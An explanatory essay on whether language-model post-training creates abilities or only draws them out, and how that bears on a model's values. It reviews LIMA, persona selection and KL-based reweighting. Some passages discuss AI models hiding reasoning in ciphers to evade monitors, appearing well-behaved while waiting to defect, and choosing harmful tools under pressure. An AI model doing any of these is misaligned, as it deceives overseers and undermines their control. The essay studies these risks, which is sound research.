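# Capability elicitation and disposition shaping in claims about post-training

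## Two questions about what post-training changes

Post-training turns a large language model from a predictor of text into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new skills or only makes the model use its existing skills more reliably. They also disagree about whether it creates the assistant's values, manner and refusals or selects them from the many characters the model could already imitate.

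The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because the verb "elicit" is used for both. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses it for drawing out an assistant's character and, when describing a common view among developers, for drawing out skills such as writing good code. But claims about character and claims about skills need different evidence. The number of mathematics problems a model solves is evidence about its abilities, but very weak evidence about whether it would lie.

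### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. In pretraining, an optimization procedure adjusts a neural network's internal numbers as it processes a vast body of text, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that the result is a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text so far and repeats. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

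A base model already works as a crude assistant when given the right prompt. The developer writes a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn because that is how such a document would continue. Marks and colleagues cite an early example from 2021 whose prompt contained fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful Assistant.

Some developers add midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that continues text prediction on documents they choose. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used such a stage to train models on stories and descriptions of AI systems that behave admirably.

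Post-training usually has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example responses and trains the model to make them more probable. The examples can come from human writers, from a stronger model or from the model's own filtered output. In preference optimization, a person or another model marks the better of two responses, and training shifts probability towards responses like the preferred one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, a program checks each answer, and training reinforces the attempts that passed, so nobody has to supply worked solutions.

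### What a model can do

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. The condition "if it tried" complicates testing, because a failed test may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the prompt drew a sloppy continuation from a model that could have done better. Testers therefore look for the best result they can get, using clear instructions, worked examples and many attempts. That result is a lower bound, since a better prompt might have improved it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for inferring rare or suppressed capabilities, which are hard to bring out in the laboratory, among the problems that still need research.

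A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose that a test has 100 problems. A base model solves 40 of them on half its attempts, another 40 on one attempt in fifty, and the remaining 20 never. After RLVR the model solves the 80 solvable problems on nine attempts in ten, and the other 20 still never. The expected scores are then:

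| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 72% |
| 10 | 47% | 80% |
| 100 | 75% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 80% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks more than three times as good, but with a thousand attempts the two models perform equally well. This kind of training is capability elicitation, which makes an ability the model already had appear more reliably. Capability creation gives the model an ability that it could not show before within the stated budget of attempts. Training would have created a capability if it had enabled the model to solve any of the 20 unsolved problems within that budget.

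A definition of a new capability has to specify how much sampling and search is allowed. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a great many strings of tokens, so with unlimited attempts almost nothing would count as new. They propose looking instead at a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite sampling and search. Some behaviours in that set are rare but turn up under repeated sampling, like the problems that the base model above solves once in fifty tries. Others lie behind what Li and Liu call barriers, where success takes a series of individually unlikely steps. A researcher who allowed one attempt per problem might therefore report an ability as new when a thousand attempts would have shown that the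 base model already had it.

Li and Liu also reject the common simplification that supervised fine-tuning only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can teach a weaker model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviour the model already had. So we can't tell whether a gain was elicitation or creation just from knowing which method was used.

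### What a model tends to do

A disposition is what a model tends to do by default across situations, including its refusals, values and manner. Many authors call this a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. A disposition is measured as a rate under ordinary conditions, not as a best result under favourable ones, though the same samples can yield both measures. If 3 of 100 sampled proofs are careful and correct, the model can write such a proof and does so 3% of the time. Disposition shaping means changing which tendencies a model shows by default, whether or not its abilities change.

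Abilities and tendencies also differ mathematically, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its method of measurement. More ability never lowers the chance of success, so the standard model of test results sets that chance at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the dependence, and σ a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A tendency, however, can be too strong as well as too weak. If a model is offered a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, the middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless model takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure $10. The paper therefore gives each question a band of suitable levels of the tendency, from a lower limit bₗ to an upper limit bᵤ, and multiplies two curves,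 σ(a(θ − bₗ)) · σ(a(bᵤ − θ)), with a scaling factor so that the peak is 1. Without the upper limit, this becomes the formula for ability.

They also warn that many existing tests mix tendency with ability, because a model may fail a hard question for either reason. To avoid this, they use questions so easy that ability is not the obstacle. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model two simulated tools that would finish the same job, one safe and one harmful, and warns it against the harmful one. It then makes the safe tool return errors while adding pressure such as a deadline. Because the harmful tool is ready-made, the model's choice shows what it would do with a dangerous ability that it may not have.

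Their results also show how much a measured disposition depends on the test conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on their measure of choosing the harmful tool when the tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding one, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. Even the format of the request matters. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued it as part of a data file. A claim about what a model does "by default" should therefore describe the setting, just as a pass@k score should state the value of k. For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's answers about hypothetical dilemmas reveal how it would act with real tools and a real task.

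### Personas

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can simulate when it produces text. According to the persona selection view, post-training selects and refines one such character. Pretraining leaves the model able to simulate many personas, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires some model of the people in it. In a dialogue with a user, the model writes the turns of another persona, the Assistant, which at first could be helpful, rude or manipulative. The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats each post-training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Each example shifts weight toward versions of the Assistant that would have given the trained response, which narrows the range of possible characters without reducing it to one. The idea has several forerunners. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued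 that a model predicting text can infer properties of the agent likely to have written it. Also in 2022, janus described language models as simulators, distinct from the characters they simulate, and Shanahan and colleagues drew on this when they described dialogue agents as role-playing. Later, nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, stressed that developers had specified little about the assistant character, so models filled in the rest. Marks and colleagues gave the view its present name and don't claim to have originated it.

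### How the answers combine

For any behaviour of a finished assistant, a researcher can ask whether the base model was able to produce it and whether the base model tended to. All four combinations occur, at least in principle:

| | The base model tends to do it | The base model does not tend to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **The base model can do it** | It names Paris as the capital of France in a factual passage | It can write a correct proof but usually writes a careless one |
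| **The base model cannot do it** | It keeps attempting translations into a language it has barely seen, and gets them wrong | It neither knows a company's private format for calling software tools nor tries to use it |

In the careless proof example, getting the model to write its good proof every time is elicitation, and it also changes what the model does by default. The source of the new carefulness is still unclear. Training may have made the Assistant character more conscientious, in which case we would expect it to take more care in bookkeeping too, or it may have taught a habit that applies only to proofs.

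Whether post-training creates new abilities does not settle whether it creates a new character. Suppose it creates no new abilities. A base model can already write both polite refusals and instructions for repairing a printer. If a developer trains it to refuse questions about one brand of printer and answer all others, the resulting disposition is probably new, because it is unlikely that any character in the pretraining text behaved that way. But if the developer trains for ordinary courtesy, the model may settle on a courteous character it learned in pretraining, and then the disposition is not new.

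Even if post-training creates abilities, the Assistant's character can still come from pretraining. Proponents of persona selection allow for this. For example, no persona in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for tool calls, so the model learns the format in post-training and treats it as something else the Assistant knows. But training heavy enough to create abilities could also create tendencies that no earlier character had.

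The two questions are easy to confuse because simulating a character is itself a capability. A base model that can write an honest adviser's lines has that capability, but it has the disposition only if it gives honest advice by default. "The values were already there" can mean that the model could simulate a character with those values or that it acted on them by default. Persona selection requires only the first, weaker claim.

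Measurements across finished models are consistent with separating capability from disposition. Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability was largely decoupled from the tendency to choose harmful tools, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from ability and propensity together than from either alone. Both studies compared models or prompted versions of models, not the same model before and after post-training. They therefore support measuring capability and propensity separately, but don't show how post-training changed either.

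Some behaviours require both an ability and a disposition. To be honest about uncertainty, a model has to distinguish questions it can answer reliably from those it cannot, and it has to be disposed to report the difference. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which names France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion. Without the date or a way to look it up, the model may be unable to tell that its answer is out of date, and a stronger tendency to admit ignorance would not by itself fix that. Another model might have usable signals of its own uncertainty and still answer confidently.

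Romero and colleagues report that a measure of the tendency to answer without knowledge helped to predict results on tests where the accompanying passage leaves half the questions unanswerable. But changing this tendency is not enough to raise the score if the model cannot tell which questions are answerable. Suppose such a model takes a test of 100 questions, 50 of them unanswerable, and gets every answerable question right when it attempts it. If it answers everything, it scores 50. If training makes it decline everything, it also scores 50, because declining is correct for the unanswerable half. If it declines half the questions at random, it gets about 25 of each kind right and again scores about 50.

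## How published arguments pass from abilities to values

The best-known claim that post-training adds little to a language model comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good responses, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote others. Human raters then compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of leading assistants on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as that of Google's Bard in 58%.

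Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. They state in a single sentence that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The first claim is about what a model can do and the second is about what it does by default, and neither implies the other.

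"Formats" is also a narrow word for what a model does by default, since it covers layout, length and perhaps tone. If a user asks whether his business plan will work, a flattering answer and a candid one can have the same layout, length and friendly tone, so learning the right format doesn't teach a model which answer to give. The word "alignment" obscures this difference because LIMA uses it to mean fitting a model to tasks and to users' preferences, while in AI safety it usually means giving a system the right aims.

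The evidence in LIMA doesn't separate the two halves either. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it is clear and friendly. Zhou and colleagues reason that if alignment is largely about style, a small set of examples should be enough, and they find that it is. But a small set would also be enough if the examples taught something deeper than style that is quick to learn.

The LIMA paper reports one small check of the model's safety. Thirteen of the training examples paired a toxic or malicious request with a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the malice was implicit. The check didn't compare LIMA with the untuned LLaMA, so we can't tell how much the thirteen examples changed the model's behavior.

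A few examples may also fail to determine a model's character, because a thousand well-behaved responses could come from an honest assistant or from a dishonest one waiting for a good opportunity. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly answer that it was meant only to explain where abilities come from, not to guarantee good behaviour, but this answer gives up any claim about values.

### What the critics tested

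Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, break the hypothesis into three claims: that pretraining supplies all of a model's knowledge, that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples brings a model to its best performance on a task. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples per task, covering school mathematics, coding, following instructions, and "multihop" questions, which require the model to combine two facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to the data, so a handful of examples did not bring the models to their best performance. The team also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers in mathematics and multihop questions. Improvements in formatting levelled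 off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using the judging prompt from LIMA, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings can therefore depend on an answer's style almost regardless of whether the answer is right. This weakens LIMA's inference from good ratings to a conclusion about capabilities.

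Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models do not learn all their capabilities in pretraining. But they add that the models may instead have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively, which would be elicitation. Accuracy on a single attempt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Their evidence about knowledge is stronger. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ends, and fine-tuned a version of the model they had already trained on multihop questions. Its accuracy on multihop questions about the events rose from 27% to 55%. The model could hardly have known most of these events before, so fine-tuning had added knowledge.

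All of this bears on the first half of the hypothesis. The finished chat version of Llama 3 8B did have a disposition to refuse questions about events after its cutoff, but attempts to train this away damaged the model, so the team left that version out. This was sensible in a study of knowledge, but it means we can learn little about refusal from it.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, rejects the word "superficial" but keeps the idea that the base model already contains what post-training brings out. It describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". "Behaviors" could include honesty as well as algebra, but the essay's evidence consists of test scores, such as a model's average rising from 35 to 48 through better post-training on mostly the same pretraining. A reader who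 concludes that post-training also extracts honesty is going beyond that evidence.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the dispute by defining the hypothesis precisely. They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a function that scores each output. The task's complexity at performance δ, C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average. C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program may also use a model's weights, θ. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

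Such a program can contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Earlier researchers had argued for the hypothesis by adapting models with few examples, few changed parameters or prompts alone. By this definition, they were all looking for short programs. One program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph of plain text, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics, while the untuned base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The reported lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible length, because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

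The definition also removes part of the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues. It requires only that a short program reach a chosen score, not the best possible score. Both sides can therefore be right, since a model may need little information to get most of the way to its best score and much more to get the rest of the way.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave values out of their argument. They write that models are "adapted" to a task, not "aligned" to it, to avoid confusion with the literature on AI safety. Someone could still apply their definition to a disposition by choosing a function that scores answers for candour, but another function could score them for flattery. A base model trained on many examples of both would probably need only a short prompt to produce either. A short program for candour would then show that candour is easy to obtain from the model, but not that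 the model tended towards it.

The lay summary of *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* is less careful. It introduces post-training as the phase that fine-tunes a model's behaviour, gives evidence about mathematics, translation and following instructions, and ends with the intuition that post-training adds little new information. A reader could easily conclude that the assistant's behaviour in general, including its values, was present before post-training.

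### A study that measured both

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured abilities and dispositions in the same models. They took LLaMA 2 base models and froze everything except the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They then trained this layer to imitate the finished chat model. Their reasoning was that a new output layer can change the model's choice of words but can't improve the processing that comes before it. For comparison, they tested a base model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples and one given a prompt with a few sample dialogues, a method called Urial. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

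| Version of LLaMA 2 7B | Mathematics problems solved | Toxicity score | Harmfulness score | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Base model with Urial prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 41% |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 42% |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 66% |
| Finished chat model | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 68% |

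On toxicity and harmful requests, the new output layer alone matched the chat model. In mathematics it recovered only 58% of the gain, on average, across the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. In one example, the model with the new layer set out a shopping problem correctly, step by step, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat model got the sum right.

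Fine-tuning on the LIMA examples made the 7-billion-parameter model somewhat more harmful than the base model, even though it solved slightly more problems. The 13-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score rose only from 0.80 to 0.82. The models learned to answer like a helpful assistant without learning to refuse harmful requests, possibly because the examples mostly teach a model to answer whatever a user asks.

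Chen and colleagues conclude that safety is largely "superficial" knowledge while reasoning goes deeper. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to this use of the word. For mathematics, the new output layer gave neither a short program nor a high score, and they see no reason to call only changes to that layer superficial. The finding about refusal still supports a narrower claim, that the base model's internal state must already have held enough information to tell these harmful requests from others, since the new layer had nothing else to work with. But the base model's harmfulness score of 0.66 shows that it didn't act on that information by default. Refusing plainly harmful questions also doesn't amount to having good values.

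### From "little is learned" to "personas explain behaviour"

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues take a different route from abilities to character. Under the heading "Post-training as elicitation", they start from the developers' view that post-training mainly draws out existing skills. They reason that the less a model learns in reinforcement learning, and the more of its computation comes from the base model, the more fully personas should explain its behaviour. If personas explained it completely, someone who understood the Assistant's traits, beliefs and aims would never be surprised by what the system did.

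Marks and colleagues argue from the view that a base model has no goals of its own and only simulates characters who have goals. If post-training then adds almost nothing, the finished system can get goals only from its characters. This is a good argument if "almost nothing" covers everything that could affect how the model chooses what to do, but the two studies they cite at this point are about abilities.

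They cite *All Code, No Thought*, by Guo and colleagues, in support of the elicitation view. The paper tested whether models can reason in ciphered text. Models could often translate a cipher into English correctly but made many more mistakes when reasoning in it. They did well in rot13, a common cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and badly in little-known ciphers. Models performed better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, and their performance improved only slowly with more fine-tuning.

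The study matters for safety because developers read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and a model that could reason in cipher might hide those signs. But the experiments measure whether a model can hide its reasoning, not whether it would. The slow improvement is evidence that this skill is hard to teach, but a model could be bad at obscure ciphers whether or not it wanted to deceive its developers.

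By contrast, Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues, in which small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability to solve them from scratch. So fine-tuning can apparently create a capability, at least in small models and on a narrow task. But this result doesn't show anything about the models' character either. A model that has learned to solve chess puzzles might be as honest as it was before and might play only when asked. To find out whether its character had changed, a researcher would have to test it on tasks other than chess, for instance by checking whether it had become more competitive or more willing to cheat.

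Researchers have since worked out better ways to tell the two kinds of learning apart. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical before training. They therefore measure how much useful information a model absorbs as it trains. Suppose the training data consist of n questions with answers. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given the model's current predictions. They add these losses up and subtract n times the average loss of the finished model on new questions:

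EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on question xᵢ with answer yᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example, and θ* is the finished model. EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose a model can at first only guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so each answer takes one bit to encode. If a single example is enough to bring out a hidden skill, the first answer takes one bit and the rest take almost none, so the EDL is about 1 bit. If the model has to guess at 500 answers before it masters the skill, the EDL is about 500 bits. If the answers are random, there is nothing to learn, so the finished model still needs one bit per answer and the EDL is close to zero.

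*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks, and reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

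A low EDL is no better evidence of a pre-existing character than a short program is. If a base model can already write both courteous and rude replies, a developer could presumably train it towards either with very little information, and the resulting assistants would be very different.

The inference from "little is learned" to "personas explain behaviour" has a further weakness, because a small change can have a large effect. Marks and colleagues give an example. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged, and the model learns a simple rule for switching to whichever persona a user responds to most. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it. Such a rule would take little learning, yet someone who fully understood each persona would still miss what drove the system. Marks and colleagues think such a mechanism would probably be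 crude and stay close to what the training had rewarded. But the inference still depends on assuming that the little the model learned includes no such rule.

### Four inferences that fail

The fact that a model's abilities existed before post-training doesn't imply that its values did too. An experiment by Marks and colleagues gives a counterexample. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, an easy probability problem for heads and a plan to poison a city's water supply for tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it kept favouring the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model behind it was also able to write either word, but it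 usually gave each result a probability of around 50%, showing no such preference.

It is equally wrong to infer that post-training added no abilities if it selected an existing persona. The Assistant can learn a new format for tool calls and stay the same character, and the model that Raghavendra and colleagues taught about recent events didn't need a new character either. The coin-flip result is consistent with this, since a character can also acquire preferences without acquiring abilities.

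Other arguments infer new goals from new abilities. Readers might draw this inference from the chess study, since a player who can plan a win seems to want one. Marks and colleagues point out that neural networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting weights, with no human games to imitate. Any goal-directed behaviour in such a network can't come from a persona, because the network never learned one. But a language model has already learned many characters before chess training starts. It may attach the new skill to one of them and use it for an aim that character already had, perhaps just answering the user's question. The model could also have gained new goals, but the new skill alone isn't enough evidence of that.

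Finally, a researcher may find a behaviour in a base model and conclude that it was the model's default. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a short Urial prompt cut the harmfulness score of the LLaMA 2 7B base model from 0.66 to 0.07 without changing any weights. Someone who saw only the second score might think the base model was cautious by default. People can easily make the same mistake when they describe refusal as a capability that base models already have, since a model that can refuse may still comply most of the time.

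### When evidence about abilities does bear on values

There are better ways to connect the two questions, but each needs a premise that the capability studies don't establish. Marks and colleagues give the strongest argument, as a separate reason to expect personas to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. It starts from the base model's ability to simulate many kinds of people with many different goals. Post-training covers a much narrower range, almost entirely dialogues between a user and an assistant. It rewards the conduct of a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person, which the model can already simulate.

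The simplest way to do well in this training is therefore to adjust an existing character, and Marks and colleagues think deep learning probably favours such solutions. They call this an inductive bias, meaning that the training method tends to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. They compare it with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers instead of growing a new limb each time.

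This argument assumes that training finds the solution of reusing a character, and that this solution continues to fit the data well enough as post-training grows. It could hold even if post-training teaches many skills. If reinforcement learning taught a model a great deal of chess, reusing a character could still be the easiest way to decide when to play and how to talk to an opponent. The fit could fail if developers trained models to control hundreds of factories directly or to act on industrial sensor readings, where no human character offers much of a guide. Marks and colleagues are unsure what will happen, but write that they did not notice personas becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

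Even if the premise is true, we can conclude only that training probably built the Assistant out of characters the model could already simulate. We still wouldn't know which character the base model would have played without post-training, or whether the resulting mixture of traits had existed before.

Alignment researchers have also debated a bolder hypothesis, that a model's values will mostly come from whichever part of its training gave it its capabilities. On this view, rewarding an already capable model for saying that it is nice teaches it to say so in similar conversations and perhaps little else. Similarly, a child who takes one ethics class at school seldom lives by it, while one raised in a religion from birth often keeps the faith. The hypothesis explains this difference mainly by whether the values were part of how the person, or the model, learned to get things done, though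 the amount of teaching about values may also matter. The habits that let a model carry out long projects are likely to steer it during those projects, so the training that formed those habits should influence its values most.

If this hypothesis is true, the origin of a model's abilities is directly relevant to its values. We would look to pretraining for the source of those values if pretraining supplies most abilities and reinforcement learning only brings them out. We would look to reinforcement learning instead if it creates the ability to pursue long projects. The answer could also differ between abilities, with conversation coming from one stage and planning from another.

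Inferring a model's values from its abilities requires the extra premise that a model can't easily use skills learned in one kind of training for aims learned in another. This is far from obvious, since people routinely use what they learned in one job for purposes their former employer never had. A developer might likewise train good motives before and after the training in skills, so that the skills end up serving those motives.

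Even flawless rewards for skill would not be enough to produce good values. A model could solve thousands of programming problems perfectly without facing a choice that affected human control over AI, and rewards for those solutions would not train it to support such control. The most important factor may be how closely the training resembles the model's eventual work, whichever stage supplied its skills. If so, brief training on realistic moral choices could shape a model's conduct more than long training on programming exercises. To test this, researchers would need to vary the values training while keeping the skills training fixed.

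## What the mathematics of reweighting says about each question

The idea that post-training only brings out what a base model already contains can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. Training multiplies the probability of each possible response by a factor that depends on the response's reward. The same formula applies to solving a problem and refusing a request, so we can use it to compare the two.

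### The reweighting formula

A developer who uses reinforcement learning usually wants high rewards without moving the model too far from its starting point. Li and Liu write this as a search for the distribution q that maximizes

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response, and R(x, y) is the reward for that response. The base model gives the response probability p₀(y|x), and the trained model gives it probability q(y|x). E[R(x, y)] is the average reward over responses sampled from q. KL(q ‖ p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p₀) over the same responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

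To find the best q, we differentiate with respect to each q(y|x), using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives R(x, y) − β[log(q/p₀) + 1] − λ = 0, and therefore

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) collects the constants and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is large, the trained model stays close to the base model. If β is small, the model concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards.

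Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that without the penalty the best solution is to produce the highest-scoring text every time. With the penalty, the solution has the form of Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior and exp(R/β) is the weight of the evidence for each text.

The formula describes the optimum, and real training may stop short of it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in training runs, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the divergence. Many developers don't rely on an explicit penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding one often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the base model.

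### A rare proof and a common refusal

When we compare two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. The log-odds of response a against response b become

log[q(a)/q(b)] = log[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

Suppose a base model writes a correct proof with probability 0.001, and that all correct proofs earn the same reward and all incorrect proofs earn the same lower reward. The log-odds of a correct proof are ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9. Raising the probability to 0.5 means raising the log-odds to zero, which takes a reward advantage of about 6.9β. Suppose the same model refuses a dangerous request half the time and the developer wants it to refuse 90% of the time. The log-odds must rise from zero to ln(0.9/0.1), which takes an advantage of about 2.2β. The proof needs an advantage only about three times as large as the refusal does.

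But training can reward a correct proof only after the model produces one. Many reinforcement learning methods sample a group of responses to one prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the responses get the same score, none is reinforced. A group of 16 samples contains at least one correct proof with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so the developer would need about 63 groups, or 1,000 samples, on average to get one useful group. With a 50% refusal rate, all 16 responses are refusals or all are compliant in only one of every 32,768 groups. Even when the model refuses 90% of the time, about 81% of groups still contain both refusals and compliant answers and so remain useful for training.

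*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) builds this weakness into a model of RLVR. In the model, some problems can drift towards zero success when all G attempts in a group fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^G if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Training on a stored set of responses has the same weakness. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that if none of the N stored responses is correct, no weighting of them can give a correct response any probability. With 16 stored attempts at the proof, none is correct about 98.4% of the time.

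The reward needed to make a rare behaviour likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the number of samples needed to see it once grows in direct proportion to its rarity. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right once in a hundred tries, the probability of a correct proof is 10⁻²⁰. Under the formula, a reward advantage of only about 46 would raise this to 0.5, but the model would need about 10²⁰ attempts to write the proof once.

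The distribution of a model's wrong answers can matter too, because two problems with the same pass rate can respond very differently to the same training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* considers a version of the formula that also raises each base probability to a power. Suppose the power is 2 and the model gives the one correct answer 20% of the time. If the other 80% all goes to one wrong answer, squaring and rescaling the probabilities cuts accuracy to about 6%, before any reward is applied. If the errors are spread evenly over 80 different answers, accuracy rises to about 83%.

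### Accessible support and its four regimes

The formula alone sets no useful limit on what training can bring out, so Li and Liu add the limit of accessible support, what a model can practically produce within a budget. They distinguish four regimes, which the following examples illustrate:

| Regime | Example | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | A refusal that already occurs half the time | Make a common behaviour more reliable |
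| Tail reweighting | A proof that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts | Find the rare successes and reinforce them |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | A proof with ten steps, each unlikely | Change how the model searches for an answer |
| Unsupported | A private file format that the model has never seen | Supply new information or change the model |

The refusal and the one-in-a-thousand proof are cases of elicitation if the budget allows enough attempts. A larger reward would not be enough for the ten-step proof, which would take about 10²⁰ tries. If a program could check each step and save the correct ones, the model would need about 100 tries per step, or 1,000 in all. Li and Liu therefore credit such gains to the combination of rewards with search, tools or feedback on partial progress, rather than to reinforcement learning alone.

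*The Invisible Leash* (2025) measures accessibility by checking, for each question, whether the base model and the trained model each produce at least one verified answer in a fixed number of samples. Training may preserve, remove or add access to a solution, or neither model may find one. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

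These tests suit questions about ability much better than questions about disposition. If an assistant's refusal rate on a dangerous request rises from 50% to 90%, or falls from 50% to 10%, the assistant can still both refuse and comply. A test of accessible support would give the same result for both changes, although the assistant would usually refuse after the first and usually help after the second.

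### The base model as a mixture of personas

To describe dispositions we need a variable for the character who is speaking. We can write the base model as

p₀(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

where z is a persona, p(z|x) is the weight the model gives that persona after reading the prompt, and p(y|x, z) is the probability that the persona would give response y. It is as if the model picked a speaker and then wrote what that speaker would say.

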